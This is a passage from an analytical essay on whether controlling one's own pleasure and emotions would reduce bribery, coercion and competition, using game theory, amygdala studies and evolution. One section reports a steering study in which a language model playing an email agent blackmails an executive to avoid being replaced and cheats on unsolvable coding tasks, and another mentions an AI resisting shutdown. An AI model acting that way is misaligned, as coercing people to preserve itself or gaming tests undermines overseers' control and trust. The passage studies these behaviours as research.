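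Guilt differs from fear of punishment because she would feel it even if nobody found out. If she expects guilt worth 60, a bribe needs a pull of more than 210 to tempt her. If she could delete her guilt the next morning, the prospect of it would no longer deter her. She may still refuse because she thinks taking bribes is wrong, a reason that doesn't depend on how she would feel afterwards.

Suppose the job is worth 1,000 to the contractor's firm, and a bribe of 100 raises his chance of getting it from 30% to 70%, an average gain of 400. If he also faces a 10% chance of a penalty worth 2,500, the bribe leaves him 50 better off on average. Switching off his greed would change little, because he would still want to keep his firm alive. Switching off his fear would make him more willing to pay. But if the official isn't tempted by the money, the bribe no longer improves his chances, and he has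 no reason to offer it. The same is true for any number of contractors, unless one of them finds out what else she wants, such as a free nursing home room for her mother.

### Threats against someone who cannot suffer

Suppose the official's rival threatens to get her sacked unless she approves a bad bid. She counts approving it as a loss of 50, because she cares about the bridge. She counts losing her job as a loss of 200, of which 120 is humiliation and worry and 80 is lost pay and lost say over repairs. If she thinks he has an even chance of getting her sacked, her expected loss from refusing is 100, so she gives in. With hedonic control, she ignores the humiliation and worry, so her expected loss from refusing falls to 40 and she refuses.

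Threats that rely only on how the victim would feel would have no force. An official who could turn off pain would not fear it. Ridicule would not work either, nor would a threat to reveal an embarrassing secret, unless the secret could also get her fired. Many everyday forms of bullying depend on such feelings, so hedonic control could make workplaces and marriages much safer.

Other threats would work as well as before. The rival could threaten to cancel the repairs she has planned for years, to have her mother thrown out of the nursing home, or to get her locked up or killed. She might feel calm as she decided she had to obey. If she lives in bliss, a death threat may even work better, because she has more pleasure to lose.

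People who make threats would probably adapt. A kidnapper who could no longer rely on pain might threaten permanent injury or harm to the victim's children. He could also threaten to take away the switch. Someone could have got a great deal from the woman with the thalamic stimulator, for example, by controlling her access to it.

The official could make herself immune to the rival's threats by deleting her desires to protect her mother, maintain the bridges and stay alive. But few people would stop loving their mother to make themselves harder to threaten, and an official who didn't care about bridges would have no reason to resist a bad bid. The rival could also still use physical force.

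The switch also affects people who make threats. The rival has less reason to threaten anyone if he deletes his ambition, but he will probably make more threats if he deletes only his fear of prison.

### A woman without fear

The person who comes closest to having switched off fear is a patient known as SM. A rare disease destroyed her amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain that helps to trigger fear. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her. The researchers took her to an exotic pet shop because she had told them for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them. She held a snake for more than three minutes and asked 15 times to touch one of the larger ones, although an employee kept warning her that they could bite. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house,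 she led the way and startled a costumed actor with a poke in the head. She could still feel other emotions, including anger, sadness and happiness.

Her life also shows how someone without fear responds to threats. People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint and have threatened to kill her, and she told the researchers that these events left her upset and angry but not afraid. National Geographic's *Meet the woman without fear* describes one attack in which she heard a church choir singing and told the attacker that if he was going to kill her, he would have to get past God's angels first. He let her go, and she walked away and returned to the same park the next day.

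The threat didn't work on SM, but knowing about danger didn't make her careful either. She knew that the snakes could bite, and she said that most people would find the researchers' horror films scary. This casts doubt on the idea that a calm official would simply weigh the penalty. An official might know the chance of being caught and the length of the prison sentence but not be influenced by either. However, SM's damage also makes it hard for her to learn to avoid danger, and she can't turn her fear back on, whereas someone with hedonic control could keep a small amount of it.

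SM has been the victim of many crimes but has no convictions. For three months, she rated 50 feelings at a time on a handheld device. Only six always stayed at the lowest level: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. She seems to have obeyed the law without much help from fear, guilt or shame. She is only one person, but her case is a reason not to assume that fearless people will do whatever they can get away with.

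Even SM's kind of fearlessness has limits. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, 2013) reports that three patients had panic attacks when they inhaled 35% carbon dioxide. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), they gasped for air and tried to tear off their masks, and later described sensations they had never felt before. Someone who copied SM's condition might therefore stay calm when threatened with a knife but panic when short of air.

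Removing fear by damaging the amygdala may also change how people treat others. *The Amygdala and Politics* reports that patients with damage to one part of the amygdala were less generous than healthy people, and their generosity fell more steeply the less close they were to the recipient. An official with that pattern might favour her relatives over strangers, a common kind of corruption.

### Fearless people in power

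Many researchers also see a lack of fear as part of psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness, dishonesty and poor impulse control. The psychologist David Lykken sounded a buzzer before giving people electric shocks and measured the electrical activity of their skin while they waited. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal of fear-evoking stimuli* reports that psychopathic people reacted less than others before the shock. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* finds close parallels between psychopathy and amygdala damage, including a weaker startle response to threats and difficulty recognising fear in other people. The threat of prison may also have little effect on someone who barely reacts to the prospect of a shock.

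But it isn't clear that psychopathic people feel less fear. Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Erik Bulten and Inti Brazil reviewed the research and found that psychopathic people have trouble detecting threats, but found little evidence that their conscious experience of fear is impaired (Medical Xpress, 2016). If they are right, psychopathic people differ from the official who has switched off her fear, because she would notice the threat without feeling afraid.

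Fearless dominance, a set of traits that combines physical fearlessness and low anxiety with charm and social dominance, is more relevant to people in power. Researchers measure it separately from impulsive antisociality, which includes egocentricity, manipulativeness and poor impulse control. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (2014), Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues surveyed 3,388 people online and found that psychopathic traits, especially those linked to fearless dominance, were moderately associated with holding leadership and management positions.

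People who score high on fearless dominance also tend to want dominance more, according to *Social dominance and multiple dimensions of psychopathology*. Most people become more submissive when someone acts dominantly towards them. In one experiment, people with psychopathy became more dominant instead, and this response was linked only to fearless dominance. This counts against the idea that people who feel no anxiety lose interest in power. But the fearless dominance scale includes social dominance, so some of its link with wanting dominance is true by definition.

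In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) tested whether fearless leaders abuse their positions more, using the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush. They asked 121 biographers and other experts to rate what each president's personality was like before he took office, then compared the ratings with historians' surveys and the historical record. Presidents with more fearless dominance performed slightly better, with the trait accounting for about 4% of the variation in one overall rating and 6% in ratings of persuasiveness. Fearless dominance had no detectable link to tolerating unethical behaviour in subordinates, to impeachment resolutions in Congress or to signs of bad character such as dishonesty, but impulsive antisociality was linked to all three.

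Theodore Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy scored highest on fearless dominance. Richard Nixon, who resigned when Congress was about to impeach him, scored below the presidential average. In the bribe model's terms, abuse of office seems to go with strong temptation and weak self-control more than with a lack of fear. The evidence is limited because all 42 men had already won power, and the experts who rated them knew how each presidency had turned out. *Whither dominance?* also warns that fearless dominance may be the part of the questionnaire that has little to do with clinical psychopathy.

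Lykken thought fearlessness could lead to either crime or heroism. *Psychopathy and Pride* explains that he expected the outcome to depend on things like warm parenting. Lilienfeld and Waldman's team describe a study of 96 prisoners that fits his view. Prisoners with more fearless dominance reported more heroic acts, such as breaking up fights, and those with more impulsive antisociality reported fewer. So a city whose officials could delete their fear would need to be careful about whom it appointed.

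Organisations may not be good at screening out people with psychopathic tendencies. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 data sets on psychopathy and leadership and found only weak correlations, Medical News Today reports. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they write that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but they also conclude that selection fails to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies.

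### Is corruption an adaptation?

Some people take office with honest intentions and abuse it later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, has proposed an evolutionary explanation. Men who used power to take more wives and better feed their own children left more descendants, so humans inherited a tendency to exploit power when they get it. But a man who announced that he planned to do this would win few followers, and people are imperfect liars. In Yudkowsky's account, a rebel had a better chance if he sincerely believed that the old chiefs were corrupt and that he would rule for everyone's good. Only after winning would he discover how much he enjoyed power, and the extra wives and meat would then seem a fair reward for his efforts.

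Yudkowsky says he has felt the temptation himself. After a reporter wrote a hostile article about him, he drafted his own version of events and realised he could make the reporter look bad without anyone challenging him. The thought alone gave him a rush comparable to the pleasure of making a discovery or helping others. He recognised what it was and resisted it, and it faded within minutes.

One anecdote can't establish where the feeling comes from. Yudkowsky also concedes that hunter-gatherer bands tend to resist anyone who tries to dominate them, so a story about tribal chiefs doesn't fit those bands well. Some tyrants may never have been corrupted by power, because their ideals were already brutal before they gained it.

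If he is right, the official could use hedonic control to stop enjoying power, but she would have to want to, and to act in time. The enjoyment might seem to her like the pleasure of doing good, which few people would choose to remove. She might also believe that she deserves more than other people, or that the city can't manage without her. Changing how much she enjoys power would not necessarily correct these beliefs, so removing the whole adaptation would take more than hedonic control. Yudkowsky puts more trust in limits on power, and thinks people who write constitutions that work deserve more praise than the wisest king.

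In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly argue that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate any more than horns do. Intelligence helped our ancestors dominate others and reproduce, so they think we tend to confuse it with the desire to dominate. Their example is Asian elephants. The females are intelligent and live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. AI systems didn't evolve by natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or to want to take over the world.

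On this view, an artificial agent would have no such adaptation to remove. But Omohundro's chess robot would resist being shut down, even without a survival instinct, so that it could keep playing. An AI system can also learn human patterns of behaviour from what people write, without having evolved them.

### Making a language model desperate or calm

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how such patterns affect the behaviour of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a pattern of activity associated with that emotion, which they call an emotion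 vector. They could then strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model worked, which they call steering.

In one test, the model played Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns that another system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and weakening the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Either strengthening "calm" or weakening "desperate" lowered it to 0%. The researchers used an early version of the model because the later one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

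Kyle's secret and the threat of replacement were the same in every condition. Changing only the model's internal activity was enough to make blackmail common or eliminate it. This is some of the best evidence for a moderate form of the claim, that changing an agent's internal state can stop it from coercing others even when it could still gain by doing so.

But strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the reduction did not depend on making the state more pleasant. Weakening "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then showed few moral reservations. That resembles the official who switches off her fear and takes the bribe. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but with very strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret to threaten Kyle.

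The researchers found a similar pattern in seven programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. As they moved from weakening "desperate" to strengthening it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. As they did the same with "calm", cheating fell from about 65% to about 10%. With "desperate" strengthened, the model could cheat without any sign of desperation in what it wrote. But strengthening "calm" also made the model more likely to agree with users when it should have corrected them. A calm official might similarly refuse to blackmail anyone but approve her boss's suggestions too readily.

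The effect was much weaker in another model. *Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test on Google's Gemma4-31B, whose weights are public, with 100 runs in each condition. The model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with "desperate" strengthened, 91% with "calm" weakened and 82% with "calm" strengthened. The differences are in the expected direction, but if steering had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 82% and 91% about 6% of the time. The high starting rate limited how much blackmail could increase, but it doesn't explain why strengthening "calm" lowered the rate by only four points.

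It is also unclear what the vectors represent. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) suggests that they may reflect the model's reading of its situation, which people describe in emotional words. The "desperate" vector might then mean something like "my options are running out", which would explain how a model steered towards desperation could stay composed while cheating. Peiris also points to tests of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which strengthening positive emotions led to more destructive actions and strengthening negative ones led to fewer. Peiris has proposed tests to distinguish the two explanations but has not run them. If the situational explanation is right, steering is less like improving someone's mood than like convincing them that they still have other options, and hedonic control would not give the official any more options.

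Neither explanation requires the model to feel anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, states that the results don't show whether language models have feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on the model's internal representations of emotions. Although the experiments show that these representations can affect whether the model blackmails or cheats, they can't establish that a person who felt calm would behave better, partly because the model may have learned from novels how desperate people behave.

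### Who holds the switch?

The researchers decided whether to steer the model toward calm or desperation. Someone else might similarly control people's pleasure switches. The rulers in Huxley's *Brave New World* decide how their subjects feel by handing out a pleasure drug called soma.

Charlie Stross, a science-fiction writer, raised the same worry in 1999 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He expected some governments to use control over motivation to choose what people wanted. He imagined a totalitarian ideology "based on the abolition of unhappiness", under which anyone who disliked the way things were would be adjusted until they were perfectly happy with it.

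Hanson agreed that a government could do this, but asked how well such people would compete with others. He pointed out that unhappiness often prompts people to try something different, so making everyone happy in a crude way could put them at a disadvantage. Still, he thought that groups of happily subservient people might do well. The rulers would also no longer hear complaints that warn them of problems, such as a bridge that is about to collapse.

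A government that can make its subjects want to obey has no need to threaten them, so it might not be coercing anyone by the definition used so far. Counting cases of coercion would make this society look freer than one where police threaten protesters, although its people would have less control over their own lives. The rulers could also remain as greedy as before, since nothing would force them to adjust themselves.

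If the rulers can turn their subjects' pleasure up and down, they can use it for bribes and threats. They could offer an official a week of bliss for approving a bid, or threaten to return her to her ordinary moods if she refused. The man whose doctor would not raise the voltage of his brain stimulator was in a mild version of this position, since someone else decided how happy the device would make him.

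A city could still require anyone who scores bids to switch off greed and leave fear on, which is the safest setting in the bribe model. But a technician would have to install the device and check the settings, and the contractor would then have a reason to bribe the technician.

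## Would agents choose to stop competing, and would those who did survive?

Even if nobody else can touch the bridge official's switch, she still has the wish to outrank her colleagues when she decides whether to delete it. Like Bostrom's system whose goal was to get a physics problem solved, she would judge the change by her present goals, so if she wants to win, deleting that wish would look like a mistake.

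Suppose deleting her ambition would add 2 to her happiness and cut her chance of heading the department from 50% to 10%. If heading the department is worth 10 to her today, she would lose 4 in expected value, so she keeps her ambition. If it is worth 3, she would lose only 1.2, so she deletes it. The mildly ambitious would therefore give up their ambition first, while the people who would do most for power would go on wanting it. With full hedonic control, she would have even less reason to delete her ambition, because she could raise her happiness by 2 directly.

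Someone who resents her own ambition has a reason to delete it whatever her mood. The official may think hers has made her a poor friend and often kept her from visiting her mother. Bostrom expected second-order desires, such as a wish to be less ambitious, to prevail once people could edit themselves. In *Superhappiness*, on the BLTC Research website, Pearce calls our wishes to be better people "often feeble echoes of our baser passions" and thinks control over our emotions would let us act on those wishes.

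Even a weak wish to be rid of her ambition might be enough to make an ambitious person stop competing. At present she has to resist her ambition whenever a vacancy comes up, but with direct control over pleasure she would have to act on that wish only once. However, she could also remove her scruples on one bad evening, and afterwards she would have none left to make her regret it.

### Two quarries

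A person who would be glad to lose her ambition may still hesitate if her rivals keep theirs. Say that Ana and Ben own the two quarries that sell gravel to the city. The price of a load is 12 minus the total number of loads they sell, and digging costs nothing. If Ana sells a loads and Ben sells b, she earns

a × (12 − a − b).

This is highest when a is 6 − b/2, and Ben's best output is likewise 6 − a/2. Both conditions hold when each sells 4 loads. The price is then 4, and each earns 16.

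Now Ana gives herself an urge to see Ben do badly. She still wants money, but she judges each outcome by her own profit minus a third of his. Her best output rises to 6 − b/3, because an extra load also lowers the price Ben gets, and she now likes that. Ben knows about the urge and cuts back, since adding to a glut earns him little. They settle at 4.8 loads for Ana and 3.6 for Ben, at a price of 3.6. She earns 17.28 and he earns 12.96.

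Ben can give himself the same urge. If both have it, each sells 4.5 loads at a price of 3 and earns 13.5.

| | Ben's urge off | Ben's urge on |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's urge off | Ana 16, Ben 16 | Ana 12.96, Ben 17.28 |
| Ana's urge on | Ana 17.28, Ben 12.96 | Ana 13.5, Ben 13.5 |

Ana earns more with the urge on, whatever Ben does. She gets 17.28 instead of 16 if his is off, and 13.5 instead of 12.96 if his is on. The same is true of Ben, so both switch it on, and each earns 2.5 less than if both had left it off. Even two calm owners who cared only about money and didn't enjoy the rivalry would do this.

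If both owners can choose any weight, a third is the only one they can share without either being able to earn more by changing it. But an owner who moves first can do better. If Ana permanently cared as much about Ben's losses as about her own gains, she would sell 6 loads whatever he did. Ben's best reply would be to care only about his own profit and sell 3 loads, earning 9 while she earned 18. An unambitious agent can therefore sometimes survive alongside an aggressive one, though in this case it earns half as much.

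Ana doesn't need the urge to compete herself, because she can hire someone who has it. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who choose how to pay their managers. When firms compete over quantity, each owner pays the manager more for extra production than it adds to the firm's profit. The manager therefore produces more, and rivals who know about the contract produce less. An owner who had deleted all her ambition could keep competing hard through her manager, provided she still wanted the money.

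Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that this result extends well beyond the quarries. They consider motives such as spite, goodwill, overconfidence or concern for status, which lead an agent to pursue a distorted version of her true payoff. In almost every game, some degree of almost any such motive gives the agent a higher true payoff than she would get by caring only about that payoff. A motive affects her payoff directly, through what it makes her do, and indirectly, through how others respond. A slight distortion shifts her actions only slightly from the best ones, so the direct loss is tiny, while the gain from others' responses can be much larger.

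In the quarry example, the two effects move Ana's profit in opposite directions. If she puts a weight of a tenth on Ben's losses and he keeps selling 4 loads, her profit falls from 16 to 15.96. If he notices her urge and adjusts how much he sells, her profit rises to 16.48.

Concern for status works in much the same way. In one of Heifetz and colleagues' examples, an agent values money plus a bonus for doing more than the average person. If Ana felt pride worth 1 for every load she sold above the average, and Ben knew it, she would sell about 4.67 loads and earn 17.11. Her pride would increase her earnings even if she got no pleasure from it. This is a problem for the claim, which implies that people would stop caring about rank once they got the feeling from another source.

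### When the urge does not pay

All these gains depend on Ben knowing Ana's motives. If she hides her urge and he goes on selling 4 loads, a weight of a third lowers her profit to 15.56. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies which outcomes last when more successful agents spread. If nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, only a Nash equilibrium can last, meaning an outcome where no agent could raise her true payoff by changing only her own behaviour. For the quarries, that means 4 loads each. An owner who could privately switch off her spite would have a financial reason to do so, because hidden spite lowers her profit.

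Dekel and colleagues found that when agents can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient. Two spiteful quarry owners earn 27 between them but could earn 36 by selling 3 loads each, so their outcome is inefficient. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains how newcomers can replace such a population by acting like the old type when they meet it and cooperating when they meet each other. The newcomers would earn 13.5 against a spiteful owner and 18 with each other. If a tenth of their dealings were with their own kind, they would average 13.95, compared with 13.5 for the old type, and gradually take over.

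This result seems to conflict with the one about spite because Heifetz and colleagues vary the strength of one motive, while Dekel and colleagues allow any preferences, including ones that treat friends and strangers differently. An owner with such preferences has to work out whom she is facing, and the effort of learning and carrying out a more complicated strategy may cancel the advantage. Hedonic control might reduce that effort if people could download a ready-made set of motives, though nobody has shown that.

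Real people usually have only a rough idea of each other's motives. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, agents observe motives with some error, and pure profit-seeking still does not take over. Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can upset an otherwise stable outcome. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that hints carrying almost no information do not have this effect, however often agents receive them. So occasionally inspecting a rival's implant could matter more than watching her face in meetings for years.

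In other contests, agents gain by competing less aggressively. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that when owners choose their managers' incentives, firms competing over quantity end up closer to perfect competition, while firms competing over price end up closer to collusion. Suppose Ana and Ben sell slightly different kinds of gravel, and each sets a price. Each sells 12 loads, minus twice their own price, plus the other's price. If both care only about profit, each charges 4 and earns 32. If Ana feels goodwill and counts a third of Ben's profit as her own, she charges about 4.36. Ben, expecting her not to undercut him, raises his price to 4.09. She then earns 32.13 and he earns 33.47. If she had felt spite and counted a third of Ben's profit as a loss, she would have earned only 31.44.

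If both feel goodwill, each earns 33.75. The results differ because when the owners compete over quantity, Ben responds to an aggressive rival by producing less, but when they compete over price, he responds to low prices by lowering his own. A person who could choose her motives might therefore choose spite when competing over quantity and goodwill when competing over price.

Ana and Ben could also agree to switch off their urges. If each could check the other's settings and a court would enforce the agreement, each would earn 16 instead of 13.5. If they agreed to sell 3 loads each, each would earn 18. The city would then pay 6 a load, twice what it pays when the owners want to ruin each other, so removing rivalry may hurt customers even though it helps the rivals.

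Perfect hedonic control makes spite less useful in one respect, because Ben backs off only if he expects Ana's urge to last. Once he has committed to 3.6 loads, she would earn more by switching the urge off and selling 4.2, which would bring her 17.64. If he expects her to do that, he has no reason to cut back. To profit from spite, she needs a way to prevent herself from switching it off. People without hedonic control don't need one, because they can't stop resenting somebody at will.

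### A monkey with nobody behind him

Ana and Ben both stay in business however they feel, but in a harsher contest, an agent that loses its drive may also lose its place. In *Influence of amygdalectomy on social behavior in monkeys* (1954), Rosvold, Mirsky and Pribram studied a group of eight male monkeys with a clear ranking. They removed the amygdala, the structure that the fearless patient SM had lost, from both sides of the top monkey's brain and returned him to the group, where he fell to the bottom of the ranking. They then operated on the monkey that had taken his place, and he fell to the bottom too.

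A third dominant monkey had the same operation and stayed on top. The researchers suggested that this was because the monkey ranked just below him was not aggressive and did not challenge him. If that is right, losing the emotions that help an animal defend its rank is dangerous only when another animal is ready to take advantage. Similarly, an official who deleted her ambition might keep her post for years if the colleague below her had done the same.

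But the experiment did not test contentment, and three animals is a very small sample. Machado and Bachevalier (2006) describe the operations as removing large amounts of tissue from the temporal lobe, so the monkeys lost more than one small structure. They also note that cells in the amygdala respond to social signals, especially faces showing fear or anger. The monkeys may have lost rank because they misread threats. In some later experiments, monkeys without an amygdala became more afraid of normal companions but less afraid of other things.

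### Who fills the vacancies?

If contented people withdraw from public life, others will take their posts. Heifetz and colleagues point out that a successful type can spread because it has more descendants, because others imitate it, or because it takes part in a larger share of interactions. Promotion is an example of the third process and can work within a single career.

Suppose that 95% of the city's engineers delete their ambition, and each of the other 5% is 20 times as likely as a contented colleague to apply for promotion. If the city chooses at random among the applicants, about 51% of those it promotes will be ambitious. After a second round at the next level up, the figure will be about 95%. Nearly all the engineers at that level would still be pursuing power, even though most of the city's engineers had given it up. The city could prevent this by drawing names from the whole staff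 instead of just the applicants, as long as contented engineers were willing to serve.

Over longer periods, reproduction matters too. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (July 2025), Schwitzgebel objected that Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* underplays how much competition would remain in its "plastic" world of plenty. Technology can't give everyone control over others. Evolution would also continue in most such worlds, because it requires only that agents reproduce at different rates and pass on traits that affect those rates. If the first advanced AI that can copy itself and "bind its descendants to a stable architecture" had copies that multiplied faster than they perished, its lineage would grow exponentially.

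The growth need not be fast. If a million contented agents exactly replaced themselves while a single agent's descendants increased by 1% a year, the descendants would outnumber the contented agents after about 1,400 years. Settling space would only postpone the shortage, because the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000, that volume would grow at most a thousandfold, while a population that kept growing by 1% a year would grow by a factor of about 10³⁹.

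Schwitzgebel adds that agents with no interest in reproducing would still have to compete with this growing population for resources. He doesn't conclude that they would have to fight, because selection can reward cooperation, loyalty and even benevolence, and superintelligent agents might work together on vast and beautiful projects. Selection might therefore limit corruption and coercion, since a lineage whose members trusted each other might outgrow one whose members took bribes. His argument is a stronger objection to the idea that agents would stop pursuing resources than to the hope that they would treat each other decently.

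Bostrom's *The future of human evolution* (2004) describes a darker version, in which evolution left to itself might go on producing complex and intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. Farming is a mild historical precedent. Early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers around them, but their land fed more people, and farmers eventually occupied most of the places where foragers had lived. Joe Carlsmith has asked whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones that favour growth and power for their own sake.

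A person who spends all day enjoying herself is vulnerable to this kind of selection. Tomasik calls wireheading evolutionarily maladaptive, because an addict who cares more about the next dose than about food, sex or power is less likely to pass on her genes. A friend of his pointed out that films, junk food and sex with birth control already satisfy human wants without helping people survive or reproduce. Tomasik writes that people are already wireheading compared with a species that had no such tastes. But this also shows that a maladaptive pleasure can last a long time when no such species is competing.

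Alexey Turchin and a co-author suggest that wild animals can't easily hack their own rewards because species that could do so died out. They think stimulating the brain's reward centres is very unlikely to wipe out humanity directly, but could shrink the population through low birth rates, overdoses and self-neglect. Societies have coped with earlier addictions because these mostly spread slowly or affected a small part of the population. Most societies then banned the new pleasure or accepted a milder form of it. A cheap method that anyone could copy from instructions might spread too fast for societies to respond in these ways.

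If most people took up such a pleasure, selection could act on how they responded to it. Tomasik expects that if a drug is common for long enough, evolution will favour organisms that don't find it very rewarding. A switch that sets pleasure directly would always be pleasurable, so selection would instead favour people who were reluctant to press it, for example because they were religious or stubborn.

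The switch would also tempt the children of ambitious parents. If a lineage grew by 3% a year but 4% of its members chose contentment each year and stopped reproducing, it would shrink. A branch that made its children unable or unwilling to use the switch would keep growing at 3%. This is why Schwitzgebel's phrase about binding descendants matters. Selection would favour agents that denied their offspring hedonic control, and the claim covers those agents least.

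### Can selection favour happy people?

Pearce replies in *Superhappiness* that people will soon choose their children's genes instead of leaving them to chance. He asks prospective parents to imagine a dial for a child's normal mood. Hardly anyone, he argues, would set it to anxiety or depression, and few depressed parents would want a depressed child. Even a slight preference for children a little happier than oneself, if it were partly heritable, would raise the average over time. He concedes that people in undifferentiated bliss would presumably always be at a reproductive disadvantage, and he hopes instead to raise the hedonic set-point.

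This is a good answer to the idea that evolution must make people miserable, but it is less convincing about ambition, since parents could choose how ambitious their children are too. A mother may want her daughter to be cheerful, but if the neighbours' children are ambitious, she may also want her daughter to get into a good school. Like Ana, she would then be choosing a motive that helps only because of how others respond to it, though all the children would be better off if none of them had it. Parents who gave their children a strong wish for large families would also have more grandchildren, so natural selection would continue even if parents chose their children's genes.

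Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* gives a more general reason to think that deliberate selection can favour gentle agents. It responds to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition will make AI systems selfish and hungry for dominance. Boudry and Friederich accept that the minimal conditions for natural selection can hold for AI, but argue that the more intelligent planners direct evolution, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. Animal breeders select hard, and they can do so for docility and against aggression. Companies might likewise compete ruthlessly to sell the most obedient AI system.

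They also point out that AI developers copy improvements from one another, which mixes lineages and weakens natural selection. The same could happen to hedonic settings. An engineer who admired a serene colleague could copy his settings directly, so the settings could spread without being inherited. Copying would spread contentment if people copied whoever seemed happiest, but ambition if they copied whoever had the best job.

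Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make superintelligent AI systems dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced on their own without human supervision. Domestication would no longer work then, because it depends on the breeder staying in control.

*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay in favour of permanent happiness, accepts that happy people must stay productive or be outcompeted by "pure replicators", agents that care about copying themselves and not about how anything feels. It proposes designing people to cycle through different kinds of happiness. In its example, two people wake up motivated and do their paid work, become highly creative in the afternoon, and relax completely at night. Each kind of pleasure gets harder to prolong and makes the next one easier to reach, so they never get stuck on one like a rat pressing a lever for reward.

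Link and Leona would partly support themselves by discovering valuable new states of mind and selling the instructions. According to the essay, this requires customers who care how they feel, and a society of pure replicators would not buy. The essay also provides a useful three-part test. To last, a way of life must do well against strong rivals, do well when everyone adopts it, and resist rivals designed to exploit it. Two quarry owners without spite easily pass the second part, since they earn 16 each instead of 13.5, but they fail the third because a single spiteful newcomer would earn 17.28 at a peaceful owner's expense.

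A patient agent could also survive by gathering and defending resources now, exactly as a more driven agent would, and using them for bliss later. Its plan to be content later would not put it at a competitive disadvantage, provided it could ensure that its future self still wanted the same things. But such an agent has not stopped pursuing power and resources, so its survival does not support the claim.

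### A referee with power of its own

Contented communities would not need to compete if they could defend themselves with few resources. Suppose a community can hold out against a rival with up to ten times its resources. If the two start with equal resources and only the rival grows, by 1% a year, the community is safe for about 231 years. To be safe forever, it would need defences that work against an attacker of any size, or it would have to keep growing too. It would also have to stay alert enough to maintain its defences, which rules out Pearce's undifferentiated bliss.

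The other option is to stop anyone from starting a growing lineage. Bostrom argued in 2004 that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of agents do best. For instance, a world authority could tax each new copy of an AI system heavily enough that copying no longer paid, or give extra resources to agents with interests besides growth. Pearce similarly writes that once people stop ageing, reproduction will have to be rare and "centrally-controlled", or the population will outgrow the planet.

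Such an authority would hold more power than any government does today, since it would decide who may reproduce and would have to find anyone who did so in secret. It could take several forms. Bostrom calls a single order with no equal or superior a "singleton", and his examples include a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI and a set of self-enforcing global norms. Norms might be the least dangerous of these, because no single official would hold all the power and be able to abuse it. A treaty between several large states could also work without a world government, if each state could inspect the others.

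Even a fair authority would have to coerce people. If it tells a couple that they will lose their home unless they give up their plan to have fifty ambitious children, it is threatening to make them worse off. It might need to make very few threats, because most contented people would never want to break the rule. But if it made none at all, nothing would stop the first lineage that ignored it from taking over.

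The authority would also be the most valuable prize anyone had ever competed for. In the promotion contest, the official and her rival each put in effort worth a quarter of the job's value to them, so anyone who still wanted a job with control over everyone's descendants would put enormous effort into getting it. Choosing the staff by lot from a contented population would keep most of those people out. The authority would then depend on inspectors who felt no ambition and perhaps no fear, but who still cared enough about the rule to enforce it.
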